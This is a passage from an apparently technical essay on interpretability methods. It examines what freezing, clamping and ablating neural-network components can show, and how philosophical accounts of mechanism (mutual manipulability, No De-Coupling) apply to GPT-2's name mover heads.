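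The last objection is that flipping at most 4.2% of answers is a null result, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% right. Wu and colleagues report about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues defend the logit difference as the better measure here because several components usually share a signal, so removing nearly half of the model's preference through one of them matters even if few answers flip. Their defense seems right, and the objection doesn't explain why one direction has a large effect when the whole activation has none.

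The two sides agree about what the patch does but disagree about whether to call it an illusion. The patch shows that this direction can control the answer, but not that the direction carries the names' order to the output on ordinary prompts. The result for the whole MLP is evidence that the direction doesn't do this. The paired sentences differed only in the names' order, so if the MLP were passing that order on, exchanging its whole activation should have moved the answer towards the other name. Either the rest of the activation normally cancels the direction's effect, or the patch created an effect that wasn't there before. Researchers who restore part of a component should therefore restore the whole component too, and be suspicious if the part has a much larger effect than the whole.

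## What does freezing a component during training show?

Freezing a component's weights during training, unlike ablating the component, lets the rest of the network learn to compensate. If a behaviour still appears, the network can learn it without training that component. But a normally trained network may still use the component for that behaviour.

Suppose a network's output is $Y = (a + b)x$, the correct output is $2x$, and both weights start at 0. Each training step changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so ordinary training ends with $a = b = 1$. If a researcher freezes $a$ at 0, training raises $b$ to 2 and the network is just as accurate. Training $a$ was therefore unnecessary, yet setting $a$ to 0 in the ordinary network halves its output. A frozen weight can also still contribute to the output. If $a$ were frozen at 0.5, $b$ would settle at 1.5, and $a$ would supply a quarter of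 the output.

### Freezing parts of a translation model

*Not all parameters are born equal* (Bogoychev, 2020) trained transformers to translate Turkish into English with some parts frozen at their random starting values. The parts were the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), the attention weights and the MLPs. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

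| Parts frozen | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| Embeddings | 22.6 |
| Attention | 22.3 |
| MLPs | 23.2 |
| Embeddings and MLPs | 21.5 |
| Embeddings and attention | 20.8 |
| Attention and MLPs | 4.4 |

Freezing attention lowered the score by 2.0 points and freezing the MLPs lowered it by 1.1, but freezing both lowered it by 19.9, which is 16.8 more than the sum of the separate losses. Freezing the embeddings along with either attention or the MLPs lowered the score by about the sum of the separate losses. Bogoychev concludes that attention and MLPs are mostly interchangeable, so either can compensate if the other stays random. A shortage of trainable weights does not explain the 19.9-point drop, because a version with smaller attention matrices still scored 17.0 when only its attention, 6% of the weights, was trained.

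The finding is about what attention and MLPs can each learn when the other is frozen. When both are trained, they may each do part of the work, as $a$ and $b$ did. The ranking also depends on the task. In a language model, freezing the embeddings raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 37.4 to 118.4, while freezing attention raised it only to 47.5.

The frozen values matter too. When Bogoychev replaced the random attention weights with diagonal matrices, which mostly copy their input, BLEU fell from 22.3 to 19.4. The trained parts had evidently been using the random attention. Doing the same to the frozen MLPs lowered BLEU by only 0.3 points.

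### Random queries and keys

Dong and colleagues used two models, Frozen-QK and MixiT, to separate the effect of learning attention weights from the effect of attention responding to the input. Both models use random attention, but only Frozen-QK's attention pattern varies with the text. In the retrieval task, a model reads up to 30 key-value pairs and must then give the value for one key. In the repeated look-up task, it must find an earlier occurrence of a token, move to the token that followed it, and repeat.

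| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated look-up | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
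| Predicting educational web text (log perplexity) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and attend to what came next, still formed in Frozen-QK. In a model trained on retrieval, a first-layer head attended to the previous token and a second-layer head attended to the correct value. This is possible because random query and key weights still set a fixed rule for which vectors match, and the embeddings and earlier layers can learn to produce vectors that match in useful ways. Dong and colleagues prove that one layer with frozen random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function of a sequence in which each output depends only on earlier inputs, if the inputs are bounded. The proof shows that suitable weights exist for the trainable parts but doesn't show that training will find them.

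MixiT could not solve retrieval, so that task needs attention that responds to the input, even if the query and key weights are random. Frozen-QK's retrieval accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the number of pairs grew. Assuming the table uses natural logarithms, Frozen-QK's perplexity was about 34% higher than the standard model's on Wikipedia and 12% higher on web text, though Dong and colleagues call its language modelling competitive.

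Freezing the MLPs had almost the opposite effect. Frozen-MLP scored 100% on retrieval and 99.89% on repeated look-up, but it memorised only 19% of 262,144 random associations, compared with 69% for Frozen-QK and 100% for the standard model. Frozen-MLP had about half as many trainable weights as the standard model, but it also stored fewer bits per trainable weight (1.13 compared with 2.98). The standard model memorised every association, so its capacity could be higher than this measurement. Dong and colleagues infer that MLPs do most of the memorising, with some help from attention.

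MixiT has also been suggested as a test of whether a task requires reasoning from the context. If MixiT succeeds, a network can solve the task without attention that adapts to the input, but a standard transformer may still use such attention to solve it. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to fix the attention patterns of a trained standard model and rerun the task.

A model with frozen components can also fail because its starting values are poor. In a random transformer, where only the embeddings and output weights learn, accuracy on ten-digit addition was 100% with two layers but 23.5% with eight. MixiT scored 100% at both depths. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to rank collapse, in which the vectors for different tokens become more alike with each layer, and they had scaled MixiT's random patterns to prevent it. The comparison suggests this explanation is right,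 but MixiT also differs from the random transformer in having trained MLPs.

### Clamping activations throughout training

A researcher can also clamp an activation, holding it at a chosen value at every training step. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used clamps to find out which part of an induction circuit delays learning. They trained transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Each input contained two labelled images and a third image to label, from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the model had to read the answer from the context. At first it guessed between the two labels, with 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, the loss (the error that training minimises) dropped suddenly to almost zero.

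The trained model had eight second-layer heads that behaved to some degree like induction heads. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by about 1% at most. Singh and colleagues then trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each network learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the full network. The heads did not learn in the same order alone as they did together. Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was the third slowest alone, so training a head alone is a poor guide to its role in the full network.

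A simplified version of their toy model explains the plateau. Suppose three quantities must multiply to 1, with loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\,bc.$$

If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01, because $b$ and $c$ are too small for a change in $a$ to reduce the error much. If a researcher clamps $b$ and $c$ at 1, the rate is $1 - a = 0.9$, about 90 times as fast, and the error then shrinks exponentially. A smooth curve under a clamp therefore suggests that the part still learning is not being slowed by another unlearned part.

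The real experiments used a network with one active second-layer head, and each clamp supplied a perfect version of one or more steps.

| What the clamp supplies | What the network must still learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| A first-layer head that always attends to the previous token | Copying that token forward, and the second layer | Similar plateau and drop |
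| The whole first-layer step | Matching the third image to an earlier one, and copying the label | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| All the matching, including the first layer | Copying the label | Smooth exponential fall |
| The copying | The first layer and the matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and the copying | The second layer's matching | Closer to exponential |

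Singh and colleagues infer that three interacting parts produce the sudden drop: passing the previous token forward, matching, and copying the label. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy. But which part causes a delay depends on the data. Matching took longer to learn when there were more classes of image, and copying took much longer when there were more possible labels. Neither change slowed the other part, but each delayed the drop in the unclamped network.

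A clamp can change more than the step it is meant to perfect. The first-layer clamp also separated two kinds of information that the residual stream normally mixes, which made the remaining task easier. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of those heads would otherwise have helped the network learn to copy.

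The researchers clamped activations because freezing weights gave inconsistent results. When they copied first-layer weights from a trained network into a new one, the second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random values. Networks that start from different values represent the same information along different directions, so the second layer must also learn which directions to read.

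Clamping a component throughout training tests something different from inserting perfect values into checkpoints saved during ordinary training. When Singh and colleagues inserted perfect values for the matching step into checkpoints, the ability to copy seemed to emerge suddenly, but it improved smoothly when they clamped matching throughout training. In ordinary training, an easy step may be unable to improve until harder ones do, so the checkpoints do not show how long the easy step takes by itself.

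*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tests whether other abilities depend on induction heads forming first, which none of these clamps does. It removes the training signal for copying instead of freezing anything. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens repeated an earlier pair, the second token was left out of the loss, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. After 5,000 steps, a model of about a billion parameters trained this way could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of random tokens gave 93.5%, so the reduction in training signal alone did not cause the drop.

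The model still learned to infer tasks from examples, such as naming a country's capital. Across 34 tasks, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues made sure none of the examples contained the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. So a model can learn to do this without strong induction heads suddenly emerging. But weaker induction heads still formed, so the experiment can't show whether a network without any induction heads would learn the same tasks.

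### Frozen weights can produce changing outputs

If a frozen neuron has a weight of 2 and receives an input of 3, it computes 6. If training elsewhere reduces its input to 1, it computes 2, although its weight has not changed. In *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026), the general form for an MLP neuron in layer $\ell$ of a transformer is

$$\text{input to neuron } i = s\,\langle w_i \odot g,\; h\rangle, \qquad h = e + \sum_{k<\ell}(A_k + M_k) + A_\ell.$$

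Here $w_i$ are the neuron's frozen weights, $g$ and $s$ are the two parts of the normalisation, $e$ is the token's embedding, and $A_k$ and $M_k$ are what the attention and MLP of layer $k$ add to the residual stream. Freezing the neuron fixes only $w_i$.

Aguilar fine-tuned language models (trained them further on new material) while keeping some neurons frozen, and traced what caused the frozen neurons' outputs to change. Attention accounted for 49% of the change, trainable MLP neurons for 27%, and frozen neurons whose own inputs had changed for the remaining 24%. Changes can therefore pass from one frozen neuron to another.

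Aguilar ran a more direct test on an image classifier by cutting the connections from trainable neurons into a frozen group. The classifier learned to recognise objects and then to read digits. With 70% of the neurons frozen and the incoming connections cut, a group chosen for its contribution to the original network kept 57.3% accuracy on the objects, far more than a random group. With the connections left intact, it kept less than a random group.

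Researchers can't simply cut these connections in a transformer, because every component shares the residual stream. When Aguilar taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B, its lowest score on three multiple-choice tests fell from 0.577 to 0.263, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Freezing all the attention weights raised the final score only to 0.356. The best of Aguilar's proposed methods, a combination called guarded freezing, raised it to 0.502. This method also froze the 35% of MLP weights whose updates seemed likely to disturb the output most. Freezing a random 35% instead gave 0.426. In each case the model learned about 99% of the new facts.

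A researcher who freezes a head's weights during fine-tuning can't assume that its role stays the same. A behaviour may disappear because the frozen head is receiving different inputs, and the head may contribute to a new behaviour with its old weights. Recording the head's output on the same prompts before and after training shows how much the output has changed, while clamping the output prevents the change.

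### Making attention heads static

Hassid and colleagues found that averaging every attention pattern in a trained model can leave performance on some tasks almost intact. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the patterns of selected heads while the rest of the network was still learning. They chose heads whose patterns varied least between inputs and replaced each pattern with its average. The static heads still copy information that depends on the text, and their copying weights continue to train.

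In a model with 124 million parameters, making 25% of the attention heads static halfway through training raised the final perplexity by 0.77%, and making 50% static raised it by 2.49%. Choosing the heads at random, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the increase at 25%. In a model with a billion parameters, making 25% static raised perplexity by 0.51%. Continuing to train the fixed patterns in the smaller model would have reduced perplexity by only about 0.01%.

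The timing of the replacement mattered much more. When Li and colleagues made a quarter of the heads static at points between 25% and 60% of the way through training, perplexity rose by 0.66% to 0.72%. It rose by 0.94% when they did so at 75%, and by 8.17% when they did so after training. Most of the damage from replacing heads after training was therefore avoidable if the other weights had time to adjust. Someone who saw only the early replacements might conclude that the heads' changing patterns hardly mattered, although the finished model relied on them.

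Larger trained models may lose little accuracy when a few heads are made static. In Qwen3-4B, making 10% of the heads static without further training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.37 percentage points across five tasks, and higher proportions lowered it further. Low variation in a head's attention pattern is also a poor guide to whether the head can be removed. With the same amount of training text, keeping an average pattern worked better than deleting the same heads.

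Freezing can improve what a network learns. After training on retrieval problems with eight pairs, models with static heads scored 54.4% on problems with 64 pairs, while ordinary and pruned models scored between 26.2% and 29.0%. Making heads static in an ordinary model that had already learned the task did not give the same consistent benefit. The improvement therefore seems to depend on how the other weights developed around the static heads, not only on the fixed patterns.

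### Needed for learning or needed for running

A component can also be necessary for learning a behaviour but unnecessary for producing it afterwards. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022) reports this in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The striatum, a brain region involved in movement, receives input from the motor cortex and the thalamus. Before training, Wolff and colleagues silenced the motor-cortex neurons that project to the striatum, and none of these rats mastered the task within 30,000 trials. Silencing the same neurons after training had no effect on performance. Silencing the thalamic input after training disrupted the skill and prevented the rats from relearning it.

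The method silenced only about half of the targeted neurons in the affected areas. It is unlikely that the remaining half were what allowed the rats to perform the learned skill, because rats in earlier experiments kept the skill even after lesions of the motor cortex. The silenced neurons also branch to other regions, so their connections to the striatum may not be the only ones that matter for learning.

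Permanent damage to an animal's brain mixes the two kinds of necessity if the animal has time to recover. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe an example in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing a song region disrupts singing but a permanent lesion causes only a temporary deficit. They compare the recovery to self-repair in neural networks, but self-repair involves no learning. A closer equivalent would be to ablate a head, test the network, then continue training and test it again.

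Running both kinds of experiment on the same component can therefore show more than running either alone, but each outcome has an alternative explanation that needs its own control.

| When the component is frozen | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | **Conclusion:** the network can acquire the behaviour without training this component. **Rival to exclude:** the frozen component still does useful work, through its starting values or its changing inputs. Ablate it in the resulting network. To learn whether an ordinary network uses it, ablate it there too. | **Conclusion:** this training procedure did not produce the behaviour without training this component. **Rival to exclude:** the starting values were poor, or the network had too little training or too few trainable weights. Try other starting values, train for longer, and freeze an equal number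 of weights elsewhere. |
| Only in the finished network | **Conclusion:** this network can produce the behaviour on the tested inputs without the component's usual output. **Rival to exclude:** another component duplicates the work or compensates during the run. Ablate likely substitutes as well, and hold them at their original outputs. | **Conclusion:** replacing the component's usual output with this value stops the behaviour in this network. **Rival to exclude:** the replacement inserts false information or creates an off-distribution state. Compare several replacement values, including ones from ordinary inputs. |

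## Do these experiments show that a component is part of the mechanism?

Suppose that freezing head 9.9 lowers the logit difference under several replacement values, and lowers it more than freezing comparable heads does. A researcher can then conclude that the head's ordinary output supports the answer. The claim that the head is part of the mechanism that produces the answer goes further. Philosophers of science have argued for two decades about what would establish such a claim, mostly using examples from neuroscience.

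Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, define a mechanism as a collection of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. Touch-sensitive neurons fire and signal through other neurons to motor neurons, which make the muscles contract. To explain the reversal mechanistically, a biologist has to identify these parts, find out what each does, and show how their organisation produces the movement. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) defines a part's function as the role it plays through its activities. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats experiments such as freezing as a way to learn what each part of a proposed mechanism contributes,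 by altering the parts piece by piece.

A mechanism is always a mechanism for a particular behavior. An attention head in GPT-2 small may be part of the mechanism for naming the indirect object but not the one for closing a bracket.

Philosophers call the relation between a mechanism and its parts constitutive relevance. Something can causally influence a result without being part of the mechanism that produces it. GPT-2's training text influenced the answer "Mary", but it belongs to the model's history and is not at work during the run. A person needs a beating heart to complete a word from its first letters, but Craver classed the heartbeat as a background condition. Being influenced by a task is not enough either. Performing a cognitive task increases blood flow in the brain, but people can still perform the task if something prevents the increase, so the increase does not contribute to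 it.

### Mutual manipulability

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test that such cases should fail. Let $S$ be the whole system and $\psi$ what it does, and let $X$ be a component and $\varphi$ what that component does. The component's activity is relevant to the system's if

1. $X$ is a part of $S$;
2. some intervention on $X$'s $\varphi$-ing changes $S$'s $\psi$-ing;
3. some intervention on $S$'s $\psi$-ing changes $X$'s $\varphi$-ing.

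This is the mutual manipulability account. Blood flow fails the second condition. The heartbeat should fail the third, because it changes little when someone starts completing words.

Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini objected that nobody can meet the third condition. Craver had required interventions in Woodward's sense, so an intervention on the whole must affect the part only through the whole. But the worm's reversal consists of what its neurons and muscles do, so changing the reversal includes changing some neuron or muscle and doesn't cause that change. Craver and colleagues make the same point by quoting the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause you to speak its first half.

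Baumgartner and Gebharter considered three causal routes by which an intervention could change both a whole and one of its parts. It could change the whole, which then changes the part; change the part, which then changes the whole; or change each separately. The first two treat a whole and its own part as cause and effect, which everyone in the debate rejects. The third is not a proper intervention, because it changes the part by a route that bypasses the whole. The same problem arises in a neural network. A researcher who swaps the prompt to get GPT-2 to name an indirect object changes attention head 9.9 through the embeddings and earlier layers, not through the naming.

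### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues reply that neuroscientists never intervene on wholes in the first place. When they tap the worm's head and record from a neuron, they intervene on the start of a process and observe its middle. The paper therefore redescribes the phenomenon as a process that runs from a starting condition, $\psi_{in}$ (the tap), to a final condition, $\psi_{out}$ (the backward movement):

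$$\psi_{in} \to \cdots \to X\text{'s } \varphi\text{-ing} \to \cdots \to \psi_{out}.$$

Every arrow now represents ordinary causation between separate events. Four conditions, called matched interlevel experiments, are together enough to show that $X$'s activity is part of the mechanism.

| Condition | In the worm | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit | Tap the head while silencing the neuron. The worm fails to reverse, or reverses differently. | Run the clean prompt with the component ablated. The answer changes. |
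| Stimulate | Inject current into the neuron. The worm reverses. | Make the component active on a prompt that does not normally produce the answer. The answer appears. |
| Observe | Tap the head and record from the neuron. It fires as the worm reverses. | Run the clean prompt and record the component. It is active when the model answers correctly. |
| Match | The activity silenced or stimulated is of the same kind as the activity recorded, and in an overlapping range. | The values removed or inserted resemble those the component has when the model performs the task. |

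The matching condition is the new one. Suppose a neuron fires in oscillating bursts when a hair touches the worm, and an experimenter then makes the worm turn by driving that neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. Both count as "activating" the neuron, but they are different activities, so the second experiment doesn't show that the bursts make the worm turn. Quantities can also fail to match. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, but it can't kill the neuron as extreme stimulation can. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general definition of "same kind" or "overlapping range". In a network, the condition would at least rule out conclusions drawn from setting a component to values it never takes on ordinary prompts.

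These experiments are evidence that a component is constitutively relevant, or part of the mechanism. According to Craver and colleagues, a component is constitutively relevant because of its causal betweenness, meaning that the starting condition contributes to producing the component's activity, which contributes to producing the final condition, in one continuous process.

### Two kidneys and a bottom bracket

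The four conditions are sufficient for a component to be part of the mechanism, but Craver and colleagues give two examples to show that they are not necessary. In one, a person's two kidneys normally both regulate the concentration of the blood plasma, but either can do it alone. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the inhibition experiment shows no effect unless the system is under strain. Each kidney is nevertheless part of the mechanism. Similarly, if two heads can each supply the right answer, inhibiting one would show no effect even though both are part of the mechanism.

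The other example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle, so it passes the inhibition test. But nobody can drive the bicycle forward by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling doesn't change the bracket, so it fails the other two tests. The bracket is a standing condition, a stable structure that lets the moving parts work. Craver and colleagues think every mechanism has standing conditions.

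The closest equivalent in a network is a component that writes the same vector on every prompt, which only ablation can detect. On this account, it could still be part of the mechanism, but freezing experiments could not establish that it is.

### Baumgartner and Casini's reply

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the new test abandons the old one's purpose. Craver wanted to distinguish good explanations, which include all and only the relevant parts, from bad ones. A test that gives only sufficient conditions can't do this, because a component that fails one of the four conditions might still be part of the mechanism, like a kidney or a bracket. In 2007, Craver excluded blood flow from the mechanism because preventing its increase leaves the task intact, but the new test doesn't justify that exclusion.

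The logic is correct, and it matters for interpretability because the four conditions give no reason to remove a superfluous head from a proposed circuit. But it is less clear that the old test did better. Craver and colleagues say that under that test, a part counted as irrelevant only if manipulation failed in both directions, and that the question remained open if it failed in one. Blood flow responds to the task, so by that rule Craver should not have excluded it.

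Baumgartner and Casini also object that defining the phenomenon as the relation between inputs and outputs turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation. Tapping the worm changes an input, whereas changing the relation itself would require rewiring the worm's brain. The test therefore manipulates only the causes and effects on either side of a component, and finding the parts of a mechanism amounts to finding the causes between input and output.

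This is a problem for philosophers who want constitution to be distinct from causation, but it may not be one for interpretability researchers. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that recent work on causality in networks defines mechanistic interpretability as explanation through a complete causal pathway from inputs to outputs. Researchers with that aim are already looking for intermediate causes.

The remaining objection is that "causally between" is ambiguous. It might mean only that the component is on a causal path, with each variable affecting the next. Then observation plus either of the other two experiments would be enough, and the matching condition would be unnecessary. It might instead mean that the values the first variable can give the component can in turn affect the last variable. Baumgartner and Casini illustrate the difference with finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone.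 Suppose that testosterone below some threshold makes hair grow, but the drug can't lower it that far. Then there is a causal path from the drug to hair growth, but no dose affects hair growth by that path.

If "part of the mechanism" has the second meaning, these experiments show that a component can pass all four conditions without ever transmitting anything. Component C can be on or off, and component D is on whenever the input is on. What C responds to and what the output requires both depend on the background.

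| Background | Does C respond to the input? | When does the output occur? | Experiment that succeeds here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, it is on regardless | When C and D are both on | Inhibit C |
| 2 | No | When C is on | Stimulate C |
| 3 | Yes | When D is on | Observe C |

C has the same "on" value in all three experiments. But in the only background where the input changes C, C doesn't affect the output, so the input doesn't affect the output through C in any background.

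Researchers could easily make this mistake with a network, because noising a head uses the clean run as its background, while denoising uses the corrupted run. Baumgartner and Casini recommend using one background throughout, blocking the alternative route, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output. For head 9.9, a researcher could run the corrupted prompt, insert the head's clean output, and hold every other head at its corrupted output. Any change in the answer would then have come from the head's response to the prompt, not from changes in other heads' outputs.

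The bracket requires a third meaning of "part", because it affects the movement but pedalling does not affect it. If things that merely modulate a process can be parts of it, then gravity and the friction of the road are parts of every bicycle's mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini see no way to exclude them except by saying that they are not parts of the bicycle. Craver and colleagues can't say this, because their account replaces the whole bicycle with a process. This is less of a problem for a neural network, because the code determines its components, which plainly include an MLP with a constant output but not the computer's power supply.

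### No De-Coupling

The alternative that Baumgartner and Casini defend is the No De-Coupling theory, which they first published in 2017. It turns the objection to mutual manipulability into a definition. If nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, then this impossibility can serve as the mark of the parts. A component is a constituent of a phenomenon $\Psi$ if it belongs to some set of components that meets four conditions:

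- **Parthood.** What the members of the set do is a spatio-temporal part of $\Psi$.
- **Coupling.** Every cause of $\Psi$ among the variables under study also changes at least one member of the set.
- **Minimality.** No member can be dropped without losing the coupling.
- **No de-coupling.** The coupling survives however many further causes of $\Psi$ researchers add to the study.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two heads, A and B, and a third head, K, is idle. The set {A} is not coupled, because changing only B changes the output without changing A. The set {A, B} is coupled, because nothing can change the output without changing A or B. Adding K violates minimality. A and B are therefore constituents and K is not, which the four matched conditions cannot show.

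The theory also handles redundant parts, such as the kidneys. Suppose that the output is the larger of the values of two heads, A and B, and both values are 2. Anything that lowers the output must lower both heads, so {A} and {B} are each coupled on their own. If we also count changes made after one head is removed, the remaining head can change the output alone, so the minimal set is {A, B} and both heads are still constituents.

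Baumgartner and Casini say that the bracket is not a constituent, because it shares no common causes with the bicycle's movement. But they also say that rust and dust can change the bracket's friction and that the bracket influences the movement, so rust seems to be a common cause of changes in both.

Chains seem to raise a further difficulty that is serious for networks. Suppose that A determines B and B determines the output. The set must include B, because something might alter B directly. But anything that alters A also alters B, so {B} is coupled without A, and minimality removes A. Taken literally, the definition would include the name movers and exclude the S-inhibition heads that influence them, or exclude both and keep only the last component in the chain.

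Researchers can also never finish checking the last condition. They can only keep looking for a cause that changes the behaviour without changing the set, and become more confident as they fail to find one. Baumgartner and Casini accept this. Their definition says what it would mean for a head not to be a part, but the evidence for that is still many failed attempts to show that it is one.

### Are the name movers part of the mechanism?

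The name mover heads of GPT-2 small are a good test case because several groups have experimented on them. The starting condition is a sentence that repeats one of two names, and the final condition is a higher score for the other name. In the proposed activity, the head attends from the last word to the name that occurs once and copies that name to the output.

When Wang and colleagues patched one head at a time and held the other heads at their clean values, the three name movers produced the largest drops in logit difference. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated this test with new software and found that the same three heads had the largest effects. But when other heads were free to respond, removing all three reduced the logit difference by only 5% in Wang and colleagues' experiment and raised it slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, in the repetition. Bayat Makou and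 colleagues rightly say that these results don't show that the heads are necessary.

The name movers are like the kidneys because other heads can make up for their loss. Holding those other heads fixed is like preventing the second kidney from working harder. The name movers meet the condition when the other heads are held fixed. Otherwise, they meet it barely or not at all, depending on how the researcher computes the replacement values.

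Whether anyone has stimulated the heads depends on what counts as their activity. Asiaee found that restoring the clean outputs of all three heads in corrupted runs recovers nearly all of the logit difference. If the heads' activity is writing a certain vector, this counts as stimulating them. But the experimenter supplied the finished vector, so the heads' own attending and copying made no difference. Wang and colleagues' copying test doesn't show how attending and copying affect the model's answer either, because it was calculated from each head's weights without running the model.

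Two experiments on other models come closer. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied GPT-2 Medium, which uses a similar circuit to name the indirect object. They gave it a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one. The model always chose a colour from the list but was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 heads that ranked among the most important for at least one of the two tasks, 25 ranked among them for both. The inhibition heads were also active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help the mover heads select the right one.

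Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. If the circuit worked as proposed, this should make the mover heads attend less to those colours. Their attention to those colours did fall, by 8.7% on average. Their contribution to the logits roughly tripled, and accuracy rose to 81.5%. When the researchers also forced a negative mover head to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy reached 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

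This experiment made the mover heads attend and copy, rather than pasting in their output. But it did so indirectly, and the inhibition heads also have a small effect on the logits by other routes. The inhibition heads also did not produce the forced attention pattern by themselves on this task. This counts against a match for the inhibition heads, and less clearly against one for the mover heads.

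The other experiment manipulated copying directly. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia models early in training, when they wrongly prefer the repeated name. A set of heads writes that name to the output. The researchers left the sentence unchanged and replaced only what these heads read at the first "John" with what they would have read if "Mary" had been there. The heads' contribution shifted from John towards Mary in all four models, and the right name's lead over its strongest competitor improved by 0.21 to 0.97 logits.

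That is good evidence of copying during an actual run, with replacement values taken from ordinary sentences. But these heads made the answer worse at that stage of training, and they are not the name movers of GPT-2 small. The same swap could test head 9.9. A researcher could make the head read "Alice" where the sentence has "Mary", run the rest of the model normally, and see whether it answers "Alice".

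Observation gives the clearest result. Wang and colleagues had found that the name movers attend mainly to the right name. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured average attention of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.46 for the three heads, but caution that attention patterns and a general tendency to copy do not show that a head copied the answer in the original run. Wang and colleagues partly address this concern with another measurement. Across 500 examples, the more a head attended to a name, the more its actual output favoured that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

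The starting condition also has to drive the activity. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from the S-inhibition heads with one from sentences about three different people, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". In the repetition, patching that signal lowered the logit difference through heads 9.9 and 10.0 but raised it slightly through 9.6, so the evidence that the signal drives 9.6 is weaker.

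Matching depends on the same choice as stimulation. The restored clean outputs match what the heads write on ordinary prompts, although they may form unusual combinations with the rest of a corrupted run. The copying test matches less well. It assumed that the head gives all its attention to a single name, but in real runs the heads' average attention to the right name is between about a half and four fifths. It also used name vectors from just after the first MLP, not the ones that reach layer 9.

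So the three heads meet all four conditions if their activity is writing a particular output and other heads cannot compensate. If their activity is instead attending to a name and copying it, the published experiments on GPT-2 small do not satisfy the stimulation condition. There is still a strong case that the heads are part of the mechanism, because recordings from real runs fit the proposed activity and similar heads in other models behave as expected.

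### From a part to an explanation

Even if head 9.9 is certainly part of the mechanism, that alone doesn't explain how the model names Mary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers already know every weight in a network and can compute every output, yet don't understand the system. By their definition, a causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process step by step from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps.

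Two standards for explaining a model are easy to confuse. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by four by doubling it twice. An explanation in which the network triples $x$ and then adds $x$ gets every output right, but predicts an intermediate value of $3x$ where the network has $2x$. The faithfulness scores that researchers usually report for circuits measure only behavioural faithfulness.

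By the second standard, the indirect-object circuit is a partial explanation. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLPs contribute. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced little difference between the two. An automated search found sets whose removal made them differ by up to 3.09 logits, almost as much as the full model's preference for the right name. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret the pattern.

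Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat locating a part as one of several tasks. Researchers also have to break the behaviour down into sub-functions, work out how the parts interact, and combine different kinds of evidence. Kästner and Crook illustrate why with the image model CLIP, which can mistake an apple for a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on the apple. A method that highlights the label as important locates the cause of the error but doesn't explain why the model relies on the label. Researchers could explain the error and predict others like it after they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name.

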